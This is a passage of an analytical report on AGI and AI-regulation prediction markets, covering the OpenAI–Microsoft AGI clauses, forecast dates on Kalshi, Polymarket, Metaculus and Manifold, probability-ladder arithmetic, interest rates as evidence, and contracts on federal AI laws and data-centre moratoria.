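- In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If it achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.
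- In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had a financial test for AGI. OpenAI needed systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.
- In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first.
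- On 27 April 2026 they removed the link between AGI and payment. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but not an exclusive one.

Traders knew these terms mattered. On Manifold's 2025 question, one user argued that OpenAI would not claim AGI for years because it first needed $100 billion in profits. Another replied that the company only had to claim it for the market to settle as Yes. The profit test governed what OpenAI could declare under its contract with Microsoft, but it did not prevent an executive from using the word in public.

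The April change could have pushed the price in either direction. OpenAI lost a financial reason to declare AGI, since a declaration would no longer free it from payments or from Microsoft's rights. But OpenAI could also make the claim casually more easily, because no panel would examine it and Microsoft had less reason to contest it. When asked about a formal declaration, Brockman mentioned the missing contractual trigger, which supports the second effect. Tech Trenches, which is very critical of OpenAI, points out that he welcomed the "AGI era" 129 days after the new deal, but concedes that the sequence doesn't prove a motive.

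Prices offer only weak evidence. In late 2025, The Information found that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026. Polymarket's price was 12% the following June, when only seven months remained. Spread evenly over the time left, the chance of an announcement had risen from about 1% a month to nearly 2%. More capable models could explain that rise as easily as the new deal could.

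OpenAI's planned stock market listing gives it another reason to encourage talk of AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* argues that the phrase "Welcome to the AGI era" has a commercial context, since investors are deciding what the company is worth while cheaper Chinese models compete with it. On the first trading day after Huang's post, shares in CoreWeave, a data centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the shares rose because OpenAI had the leading model again. If he is right, Astra's performance would have lifted the shares even without the word AGI.

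A formal declaration carries its own risks. Investors can sue a company that misleads them, and "we have achieved AGI" would be hard to defend in a share prospectus when nobody agrees what it means. It would also attract attention from governments at a difficult time. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. A personal remark by the company's president brings much of the same publicity with less legal risk, which may be why there is a statement that almost meets the contracts' terms but no formal declaration.

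### How far Astra meets definitions based on ability

OpenAI's charter has defined AGI since 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A contract based on that definition would need evidence about how well a model does such work, and the launch of GPT-6 Astra provided only part of it. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* found no GDPval score in the launch materials. According to Business Standard, Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step process. Those scores don't compare Astra with human workers, so they don't show whether it meets the charter's definition.

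Astra's best-known result, a 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, doesn't settle the matter either. ARC Prize has said that solving its puzzles is not proof of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the puzzles have fixed rules and clear solutions, unlike most of the real world, and the score also depended on the harness.

Other definitions are stricter. Roytburg cites one that requires AI to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this idea into ten tests, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached that standard. He had recently asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his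 playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and it succeeded only after he supervised it for three hours.

Halperin prefers to look for signs of AGI in real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real rates, so investors who expected AI to produce growth of 10% a year would push them close to 10%. Astra barely moved real rates. Although many other things affect interest rates and investors could be wrong, an executive cannot raise rates just by using the word AGI.

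### What the Metaculus questions require

Metaculus has two long-running questions that replace the announcement with a list of tests. One asks when a "weakly general AI" will appear and the other asks about the "first general AI system". In each case a single system has to pass all four tests, be publicly announced, and be integrated enough to explain how it did the tasks. Different models have passed some of the tests separately:

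| Question | Test | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Convince judges that it is human in a text conversation, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot award | Partial: models have fooled people in short chats |
| Weakly general | Score at least 90% on Winogrande, a set of common-sense language puzzles | Met by models trained for the task |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data | Score reached; training condition hard to check |
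| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Specialised programs have explored them with far more play |
| First general | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine | No recognised pass |
| First general | Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model car from written instructions, using robotic equipment | No recognised pass |
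| First general | Score at least 75% in every subject of the MMLU exam questions and 90% on average | Average reached; the minimum for each subject needs separate checking |
| First general | Solve at least 90% of interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | No recognised pass; companies rarely report this score |

A test that an AI model can pass easily may still be hard to verify. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT mathematics section in 2023, well above the roughly 600 required. But developers train large models on huge amounts of internet text, which almost certainly include more than ten SAT papers, so a company might have to train a separate model to meet the contract's limit on SAT papers in the training data.

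GPT-4 scored 22% on APPS in an early test, and coding models have improved enormously since then. A current model might pass, but companies now compete on newer benchmarks and have little reason to run this one. A question like this can stay open after AI has acquired the ability it describes, because nobody has done the test in the required way.

The car is a bigger obstacle. It requires vision, planning and fine control of physical parts, while Astra works through a computer. Someone who defines AGI by intellectual ability alone could therefore believe that AGI exists and still expect the "first general AI system" question to stay open for years.

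### How Manifold's creators decide

Manifold's AGI markets usually rely on a general description of AGI rather than an announcement or a fixed list of tests. One series has markets on whether AGI will arrive before each of several years. It describes AGI as a system that could in theory perform any intellectual task a human can, and lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience, but sets no scores.

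The question's creator decides when a system fits that description. The creator can settle the market as Yes or No, choose a percentage that splits the payout, or cancel it and return people's mana. Traders can argue in the comments, and Manifold's moderators can step in if a creator disappears or makes an obviously wrong decision. Few decisions would be obviously wrong on a question this open, so two creators could judge Astra differently and settle identical questions in opposite ways.

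Traders are therefore forecasting the creator's judgement as well as the technology. The creator's comments on current models can help, because someone who already considers Astra close to AGI will probably settle the market earlier than someone who thinks AGI requires a robot that can assemble a car.

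## When do markets and forecasters expect AGI, and why do their dates differ?

Published forecasts of AGI differ by decades. In June 2026, Kalshi's traders gave a 64% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2029. In a survey that spring, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI to arrive in 2050.

The table gives recent figures from each venue and the event each one forecasts. A median date is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. The Kalshi prices come from Solflare, and the Manifold date comes from The Information. The figure for AI researchers comes from a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, as reported by Sarma and colleagues. All these figures predate the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

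| Forecasters | What has to happen | Date of figure | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi traders | Any company announces that it has AGI | 8 June 2026 | 64% before 2029; 71% before 2030; 73% before 2031 |
| Kalshi traders | OpenAI announces AGI | 3 April 2026 | 15% before 2027; 26% before 2028; 44% before 2030 |
| Polymarket traders | OpenAI announces AGI | 3 June 2026 | 12% before 2027 |
| Metaculus users | A "weakly general" AI passes four tests | 26 July 2026 | Median August 2028 |
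| Metaculus users | The "first general AI system" passes four harder tests, one of them with a robot | 26 July 2026 | Median October 2032 |
| Manifold traders | AGI exists, in the judgement of the question's creator | Late 2025 | Even odds around 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI outdoes 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
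| The same panel's superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2023 | Median 2047 |

### How the dates have moved since 2025

Over a longer period, the forecast dates have moved much earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus's median was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. At one point in 2025 the median was the middle of 2030, but it then moved back by about three years, to 2033, and by July 2026 it was October 2032. These figures don't support the claim in TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) that the shift toward earlier dates is accelerating.

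Part of the move to later dates can happen without forecasters changing their minds, because each year that passes without AGI rules out the earliest dates and pushes the median back. The changes are also small compared with the uncertainty. When the median was mid-2030, the middle half of the forecasts ran from December 2026 to March 2039.

Manifold's date appears to have moved further. In 2025 its traders gave AGI a 47% chance of arriving before 2028 and 57% before 2029, which put even odds early in 2028. By the end of the year, The Information was reporting even odds around 2036. The two figures may come from different markets, whose creators set their own definitions of AGI, so the eight-year gap may not mean that traders changed their minds.

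Traders became less confident that OpenAI would soon announce AGI. During 2025, contracts on an announcement that year traded at 24% on Kalshi and 27% on Polymarket. No announcement came, and by late 2025 prices on both exchanges implied an 11% to 15% chance of one in 2026.

Kalshi's price for a more distant deadline, an OpenAI announcement before 2030, rose slightly. It was 40% in January 2026, according to TechBullion, and 42% in early February, according to *The Race to Singularity* (2026), a promotional article in Mammoth Times. By 3 April it was 44%. With no news, a price of 40% in January should have fallen to about 38% by April, because less time remained. If the two earlier figures are right, traders' confidence grew by about 6 points, more than the 4-point rise in price, though a wide bid-ask spread could account for some of that.

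### How to read a date ladder

The contracts on a ladder overlap. An OpenAI announcement in 2026 would pay holders of all three Kalshi contracts, so their prices of 15%, 26% and 44% can't be added together. As with the ladders on model releases, subtracting each price from the next gives the chance for each period, which is 11% for 2027 and 18% for 2028–29.

Those two figures seem to show the chance rising, but the second covers two years. It also includes only the cases in which OpenAI has announced nothing by the end of 2027. To compare periods fairly, divide by the chance that the event is still to come:

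Chance in a period, given no earlier announcement = (later price − earlier price) ÷ (1 − earlier price)

| Period | Chance of an announcement in the period | Chance of none before it | Chance in the period, given none before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April to end of 2026 | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| 2027 | 11% | 85% | 13% |
| 2028–29 | 18% | 74% | 24%, or 13% a year |
| 2030 or later, or never | 56% | – | – |

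The last step for 2028–29 turns a two-year chance into a yearly one. The chance of no announcement falls from 74% to 56% over the two years, so if there has been none before 2028, the chance of none in 2028–29 is 56 ÷ 74, or 76%. The square root of 0.76 is 0.87, so the chance of an announcement is 13% in each year, provided there has been none earlier.

Traders therefore saw a steady chance of about 13% each year from 2027 to 2029, and did not appear to expect AGI by any particular date. The annual rate for 2026 was higher, because 15% in nine months is equivalent to nearly 20% in a full year. If the chance stayed at 13% a year after 2029, the overall chance of an announcement would pass 50% late in 2030.

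This arithmetic magnifies small pricing errors. If each price could be off by 2 cents, the chance for 2027 could be anywhere from 8% to 17%.

The ladder for any company shows how misleading the result can be. Its prices imply a chance of about 33% a year from June 2026 to the end of 2028, then 19% in 2029 and 7% in 2030. A trader could argue that if nobody has claimed AGI by 2030, progress has probably stalled or companies have stopped using the term. But the 7% depends on a 2-cent gap between the last two prices. An error of 2 cents in each price could raise it to 19% or lower it to zero, so it's better to ignore the apparent drop.

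### Do related prices agree?

The probability of an announcement can't fall as the deadline gets later, and an announcement by any company can't be less likely than one by OpenAI alone. Kalshi's prices follow both rules. Taken at face value, its prices for an announcement before 2030 (71% for any company and 44% for OpenAI) imply a 48% chance (27 ÷ 56) that another company makes one by then if OpenAI doesn't. That seems plausible given how many rivals OpenAI has.

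If the order were reversed, a trader could in principle profit without any view on AGI. Suppose the any-company contract cost 40 cents and the OpenAI contract 44. Buying Yes on the first and No on the second would cost 96 cents:

- If OpenAI announces AGI, the first contract pays $1.
- If nobody does, the second pays $1.
- If only another company does, both pay, for a total of $2.

The guaranteed profit is 4 cents on 96, but if the trader has to wait almost four years for it, the return is only about 1% a year, less than a savings account would pay. The guarantee also fails if a vague statement from OpenAI settles only the OpenAI contract as Yes, because both shares then pay nothing. Prices on distant events can therefore contradict each other for a long time before anyone has a good reason to correct them.

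Comparing prices from different days requires an allowance for time. Kalshi's price for an OpenAI announcement in 2026 was 15% on 3 April, and Polymarket's was 12% on 3 June. Spreading the 15% evenly over the 272 days left in the year gives this chance for the 211 days left in June:

1 − 0.85^(211 ÷ 272) = 12%

So traders on the two exchanges did not disagree. Two months had passed without an announcement, and that alone accounts for the lower price.

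In 2025, Manifold's traders put the chance of AGI arriving that year, from any company, at 14%, while the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI was 24% on Kalshi and 27% on Polymarket. These prices would be inconsistent if all three measured the arrival of AGI, because AGI from any company is at least as likely as AGI from OpenAI alone. Some traders on the real-money exchanges evidently either thought OpenAI might claim AGI without having built it or were more optimistic than Manifold's users.

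### What it costs to wait

A trader who buys a long-dated contract gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays out in four years. A safe investment returning 4% a year would turn each dollar into $1.17 over that time.

- The buyer of a Yes share gives up 0.60 × 1.17, or 70 cents, so Yes is worth buying only for someone who puts the chance at 70% or more.
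- The buyer of a No share gives up 0.40 × 1.17, or 47 cents, so No is worth buying only for someone who puts the chance of No at 47% or more. That means a chance of 53% or less for Yes.

Nobody whose estimate lies between 53% and 70% trades, so a price of 60 cents is compatible with a wide range of opinion among people who follow AI closely. The gap is 17 points at this price and at most others. It grows with the time until the contract resolves, from 4 points for a one-year contract to 37 for an eight-year contract.

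Exchanges can narrow the gap by paying interest on money in open positions, as Kalshi does, or a holding reward for keeping a position open. The next table assumes the exchange calculates the payment on what the trader paid for the shares.

| Yearly payment by the exchange | Yes is worth buying above | No is worth buying below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 53% |
| 3% | 63% | 58% |
| 4% | 60% | 60% |

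If the exchange's payment matches the safe return, waiting costs the trader nothing, and the price can again be read as a break-even probability. But an exchange can usually change its rate, so a trader who buys a four-year contract doesn't know what rate the exchange will pay in the third year.

The distortion is worst for unlikely events. At a price of 10 cents, a No share costs 90 cents and gains 11% over four years if it pays, while the safe investment gains 17%. Unless the exchange pays interest, even someone certain that AGI won't arrive in that time has no financial reason to bet against it. The same is true of any four-year contract priced below about 15 cents. A few enthusiasts can therefore raise the price of an unlikely, distant event without anyone betting it back down, which is a reason to distrust prices that imply a small chance of AGI by a date many years away.

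If an exchange settles the contract as soon as a company announces AGI, Yes holders may also be paid early, while No holders have to wait for the deadline. If an announcement would come after two years on average, Yes at 60 cents is worth buying for someone who puts the chance at 65% or more, rather than the 70% needed if Yes holders also had to wait for the deadline. No is still worth buying only for someone who puts the chance at 53% or less. This tends to push the price of Yes up.

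Traders can also sell before the deadline. Someone who thinks a new model will make others more optimistic within months can buy now and sell to them instead of waiting four years. But that trader is forecasting other people's opinions and needs a buyer at a good price.

### Would the winnings be worth having?

A contract on AGI has an unusual problem because AGI could change the value of the money the contract pays. If AGI made almost everyone rich, an extra dollar would matter less to the winner. If it caused a catastrophe, the exchange might no longer exist, or the winner might be dead.

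Let v be the value of a dollar to a trader after AGI, compared with a dollar if AGI doesn't arrive. At a price of P, a Yes share gains (1 − P) dollars, each worth v, if AGI arrives, and loses P dollars if it doesn't. The trader breaks even when

P ÷ (1 − P) = v × p ÷ (1 − p)

where p is the chance the trader gives AGI. For someone who thinks AGI is as likely as not, p is 50% and the right-hand side is simply v. If a dollar is worth half as much after AGI, this trader will pay only 33 cents for a contract with a 50% chance of paying. If the only worry is a one-in-five chance of being unable to collect after AGI, the figure is 44 cents.

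The effect can also go the other way. A translator who expects AGI to take away their income might value a dollar twice as much afterwards and so pay up to 67 cents for the same contract as insurance. The market price would then depend partly on whether more money came from people who expected AGI to make them rich or from those who expected it to make them poor.

This is a minor concern for the contracts that Kalshi and Polymarket list, because they pay on an announcement, and a company can announce AGI without any change in what a dollar buys. It would be a serious problem for a real-money contract on AI that transforms the economy or escapes human control. Metaculus partly avoids the problem because its users stake no money, but a forecaster who expects the world to be unrecognisable after AGI may not care much about their score either.

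### What interest rates suggest

Interest rates give another view of what people expect, without any need for an agreed definition of AGI. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI for decades. Their reasoning starts from saving. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. So do people who expect AI to kill them. Less saving and more borrowing push up real interest rates, so investors who expected either outcome should already have driven long-term rates up. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

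Real interest rate = impatience + expected growth in spending per person + yearly risk of extinction

Impatience here means how much people prefer spending now to spending later. If impatience is 1% and people expect 2% growth, the real interest rate is 3%. If they expect 10% growth, the rate is 11%. Halperin's rule of thumb comes from this calculation.

Roytburg reports that real interest rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. The increase is large, but it began when central banks were holding rates unusually low during the pandemic. Halperin attributes some of it to the owners of the largest data centres, who now invest the equivalent of about 2% of US economic output a year. Heavy borrowing to build data centres raises rates whether or not it leads to AGI.

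Rates also reflect an average over many possible futures, so a small chance of AGI has only a small effect on them. If investors saw a 10% chance of 10% growth and otherwise expected 2%, the real rate would rise by 0.8 points under the rule of thumb. That increase would be hard to detect among all the other influences on rates since 2021, even though a 10% chance of such growth would be extraordinary.

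Studying the days around model releases should remove some of those other influences. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at MIT, found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major releases and stayed lower for weeks. Halperin takes this as a sign that the models disappointed investors. But yields would also fall if a strong new model made people fear for their jobs and save more, so the fall alone doesn't show what investors thought of the technology.

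That ambiguity is one of several objections to using interest rates as a forecast of AGI:

- The gains from AGI might go mainly to the owners of AI companies. Most people would then not expect to spend more, and might save harder in order to own a share.
- Investors might respond to danger by buying government bonds, which lowers yields. Halperin himself mentions such a flight to safety as a reason not to rely on share prices, but it would distort bond yields as well.
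- Few of the people who hold bonds follow AI closely. Someone convinced that rates will soar can bet on it, but may need to borrow heavily and hold the position for years before others agree.
- AGI could exist well before it affects growth. Sarma and colleagues note that US manufacturing took two to four decades to become more productive after it began adopting electricity, though they expect software to spread faster.

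Share prices are no easier to interpret. A share is worth the discounted value of future profits, so if AGI raised interest rates, Nvidia's shares could fall even as its profits grew. OpenAI and Anthropic could also compete so hard that neither became very profitable.

Interest rates are evidence against the idea that most investors expect explosive growth soon. In a survey that Halperin helped run, most groups, from the general public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. By his rule, that would raise real rates by half a point, which is consistent with the bond market. But rates give little evidence of when AI will match people at intellectual work, because someone could expect that by 2030 and still expect modest growth for a decade afterwards.

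### Why the dates differ

The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that was 80%. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50), so the date by which the panel sees AGI as likely as not must be after 2050. The condition therefore does not explain why the panel's dates are later than the markets', since removing it would widen the gap.

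Differences in definition explain much more. Sarma and colleagues argue that markets need criteria that somebody can check, and that this narrows the target and makes it easier to reach. Market dates would then be earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. Their best evidence is a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for "full automation of labor", which sounds like a similar goal, was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues add that different phrasing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

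Checkable criteria can make a target harder or easier to meet. The requirement to assemble a model car in Metaculus's "first general AI system" question probably makes its date later than it would be for purely intellectual work. The announcement contracts are biased toward earlier dates, since a company can meet their terms without having built AGI.

Who takes part seems to matter less, at least within the panel, where experts and superforecasters answered the same question under the same condition and their medians were only three years apart. The people who choose to forecast AI on Metaculus or trade on Kalshi may differ more from the wider population. Sarma and colleagues suspect that these groups lean towards technologists, and warn that people with a financial stake in AI could push up thinly traded prices to make AGI look close. Asking Metaculus's users the panel's exact question would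 show how much of the 18-year gap between the Metaculus and panel medians comes from the people and how much from the definition.

Surveys may also be biased, because past forecasters have tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, although the evidence for this pattern is limited. The panel's median of 2050 fits the pattern, since it was 24 years away. Metaculus's median does not, as it fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to about six in 2026.

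Some disagreement remains even when the question is precise. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts whether, by 2040, AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a small set of famous mathematics problems with a $1 million reward each. A quarter put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. They had little room to disagree about what counted as success, so most of that difference must reflect their views on how fast AI will improve.

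People who have built leading AI systems disagree too. TechBullion reports that Demis Hassabis, who cofounded Google DeepMind, gave AGI about a 50% chance by 2030, while Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it was a decade away. Good records on other questions can't show who is right, because forecasters who are well calibrated on events a few months ahead may not be well calibrated on something that has never happened.

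## What do contracts on AI regulation measure?

A contract on AI regulation pays out on one particular legal act, such as a federal law restricting AI systems or a state law halting construction of data centres. Exchanges have to choose a specific act because "aggressive regulation" has no agreed test. In 2026 governments also acted on AI through executive orders, requests to companies and a voluntary accord, but most of these contracts would not pay out on any of those actions.

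### The two contracts on a federal law

Polymarket's contract on an AI safety bill pays if the president signs a bill containing at least one of four provisions by 31 December 2026. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* reproduces the rules. Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION* sets out the terms of its nearly identical contract.

| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| What the law has to restrict | AI systems | Products that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots |
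| Ban on creating them | Counts | Counts |
| Limits on training | Count | Count |
| Limits on use, such as dealing with customers | Count | Count |
| Required human oversight | Counts | Not listed |
| Limits on foreign products or on exports | Not listed | Count, if aimed at AI |
| How the bill becomes law | "Signed into federal law" | Congress.gov lists it as law |

The difference in the last row could decide a payout. A bill can become law without the president's signature if it is left unsigned for ten days while Congress is in session, or if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Kalshi's contract would pay in both cases, but Polymarket's would not if read literally. Polymarket's rules for a series on other bills, reproduced in Accrue's *Which bills will become law in 2026*, explicitly accept both routes, so UMA's voters might decide that Polymarket meant to include them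 here too.

Neither contract sets a minimum level of strictness. Polymarket's contract has "safety" in its title but not in its rules. A cap on the size of all new models would trigger the $1 payout, and so would a ban on AI customer service in a single industry. A clause requiring human control over AI in one weapons programme might also qualify.

A law that merely mentions AI does not settle these contracts as Yes. In May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, but places no limits on AI products. Kalshi's contract for that year was still open in December, at 1 cent, according to Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* also distinguishes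 between regulating AI and mentioning it, and its forecasters' final forecast was 1%. Polymarket's 2025 contract, which had traded $110,000 according to Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025*, settled as No.

### Which government actions would count

The next table ranks government actions by how firmly they bind AI companies. The last column covers both federal contracts.

| Action | Legal force | Example | Could it settle the contracts as Yes? |
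|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Binds companies nationwide | A ban on releasing certain models | Yes |
| Federal agency rule | Binds companies, within powers Congress has granted | A new export rule for chips | No |
| State law | Binds companies in that state unless federal law overrides it | California's data centre laws of 21 September 2026 | No |
| Executive order | Directs government agencies, and a successor can revoke it | New York's pause on data centre permits | No |
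| Voluntary accord | None | The White House accord of 29 September 2026 | No |

Illinois's SB 315 is a state measure, so it could not settle either US contract as Yes, however strict its terms. European law could not either, even if it affects American companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a fine that size could change how an American company trains its models.

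Metaculus has a broader question, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which counts either measure in 2026. On 26 July, its 820 forecasters gave a 21% chance. Users had listed a "watered down" executive order as a reason for a lower forecast, so they evidently did not expect every order on AI to qualify. As a reason for a higher forecast, they cited a June report that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model, though such a request can delay a model without any law or order.

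Other questions concern laws that would reduce regulation. In Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, traders bet on whether Congress will override state AI laws. Its creator would also count a law that penalises states for regulating AI but leaves their rules in place. The implied probability fell from 38% in November 2025 to 24% in March 2026, but the market uses play money and has had little trading.

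If Congress passed a bill that replaced strict state laws with a mild federal limit on AI use, the Manifold question and the two contracts on a federal AI law would all resolve Yes. The federal contracts would rise to $1 even though the rules had become looser, so their prices don't measure how strict regulation is.

### When a moratorium is not a bill

Polymarket's contract on data centres covers a wider area. The rules in Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* require a bill that prohibits or suspends approvals for new AI data centres or major expansions "anywhere in the United States" and is "passed into law" by 31 December.

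The price rose steeply in the spring, from 25.5% around 12 March (PolyPulse, *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*) to 81% on 24 April (Orrery, *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*). Orrery recorded a gain of 33 points in the last week of that period. In mid-May people were buying and selling Yes at 91 to 95 cents, mostly in trades of less than $100. The contract was still open on 12 June, with a total volume of $38,162.

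Events in Maine may have caused part of the rise. Legislators there approved a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Traders may also have expected a local ban to count, since counties and cities had imposed most of the existing restrictions.

New York came closer when both houses of its legislature passed a bill on 4 June to halt permits for one year for data centres expected to draw more than 20 megawatts, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. Instead of signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on 14 July that paused state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. An official told reporters that this was the fastest way to act while talks with the legislature continued, according to National Law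 Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*.

In July, New York's moratorium therefore rested on an order, and the bill was not yet law. Neither meets Polymarket's rules, but Hochul could still meet them by signing the bill, or a compromise version, before the deadline. A dispute is still possible because the rules also allow for "a consensus of credible reporting", and much of the reporting described the order as a statewide moratorium. One law firm's article was headlined *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*.

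Yes holders could also argue that Seattle's moratorium on new data centre sites, which the city has passed according to Mondaq, counts because Seattle is in the United States and its council calls draft ordinances "council bills". But the contract stayed open through a spring when local governments were already imposing bans, which suggests that traders and proposers did not regard city and county measures as enough. California's laws don't meet the rules, because none of the seven listed in CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities* is a moratorium. They cover matters such as reporting, water use and electricity costs.

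The contracts overlap little. In March Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the year's strongest proposal, a bill to stop companies building new data centres nationwide until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. If it became law, the moratorium contract would pay out, but the safety bill contract probably would not, because the bill restricts data centre construction rather than AI systems.

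### From a bill to a price

In recent two-year Congresses, about 2% of the bills introduced have become law. That is a reasonable starting point for a price, but a bill can fail at several points, and the contract adds two conditions of its own, the deadline and the wording:

Chance of a payout = chance that a committee approves the bill × chance that one chamber passes it × chance that the other agrees × chance that it becomes law in time × chance that its text qualifies

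Each probability in the next table is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The first four figures for a stand-alone bill are illustrative, chosen to multiply to about 2%. The other column is for a rider, a provision that Congress attaches to a different bill, in this case the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades.

| Step | Stand-alone AI bill | Rider on the defence bill |
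|---|---|---|
| A committee approves the bill, or a chamber adds the rider | 10% | 20% |
| The first chamber passes it | 60% | 100% |
| The other chamber agrees to the same text | 40% | 40% |
| It becomes law by 31 December | 90% | 90% |
| The text meets the contract's rules | 50% | 50% |
| The contract pays | 1.1% | 3.6% |

The rider is more than three times as likely to lead to a payout because it does not need its own majority in the first chamber. The difference grows if the president opposes AI rules. Suppose this opposition cuts a stand-alone bill's chance of becoming law, once both chambers have passed it, from 90% to 30%. The bill's chance of leading to a payout then falls to 0.4%, but the rider's barely changes, because few presidents want to veto the defence bill over one clause.

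Only one qualifying law is needed, so the number of attempts matters too. With ten stand-alone bills like this one and one rider, all independent of each other, the chance of at least one payout is

1 − (0.989¹⁰ × 0.964) = 14%

The bills are not independent, though, since they face the same committees, party leaders and president. If all ten passed or failed together, the total would be about 5%. Polymarket's price of 9% in early June is between that figure and the one for independent bills, but its price of 27% in late April is hard to explain unless a rider had a much better chance of becoming law. If both chambers had already put the same AI clause in their versions of the defence bill, the rider alone would give a 45% chance (0.90 × 0.50). Traders would then be betting mostly on how the exchange would interpret the clause.

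Prices on other bills show that traders see a large risk of failure late in the process. The Protect College Sports Act passed the Senate by 77 votes to 22, yet Sports Illustrated's *Protect College Sports Bill Not Expected to Get Through House on Kalshi* reported that traders gave it about a 50% chance of becoming law before 2027. The CLARITY Act, on cryptocurrency markets, passed the House in July 2025. Frances's *CLARITY Act Odds Fall From 47% to 32% Across Senate Ladder* reports that in mid-September 2026 traders gave a 53% chance that more than 50 senators would vote for it, and quotes a post putting the chance of enactment that year at 20%. Dividing 20 by 53 gives a 38% chance that the bill would become law even if it won that Senate vote. By 10 October the chance of enactment was 5%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026).

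A contract can also resolve No on a bill that becomes law, if that happens after the contract's deadline. Congress overrode the veto of the defence bill for fiscal year 2021 on 1 January 2021, so a rider on that bill would have missed a 31 December deadline by one day.

### How the prices moved in 2026

The early Kalshi prices in the next table come from Octagon AI's and Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*. The Polymarket prices for April and May come from Struct and Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*. Those for June come from ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* and *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*.

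| Date | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 (Kalshi's contract opens) | – | 25% |
| 15 March 2026 | – | 32% |
| 27 April | 27% | – |
| 18 May | 30% | – |
| 3 June | 9% | 17% |

Polymarket's price fell by 21 points in 16 days. The passing of time explains less than two of those points, so either traders learned something or a few of them moved a thinly traded market. The second explanation is plausible because Orrery recorded a seven-point fall to 23% within a day, alongside a volume of only $151.51.

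Kalshi's contract had even less trading, with a total of $7,123 by 3 June, $31 of it in the previous day. In an earlier snapshot from Octagon AI, Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 73, so buying both would have cost $1.05 for a guaranteed $1. Kalshi's rules cover exports and foreign products, which may justify a higher price than Polymarket's, but with so little trading, the eight-point gap in June could also be noise.

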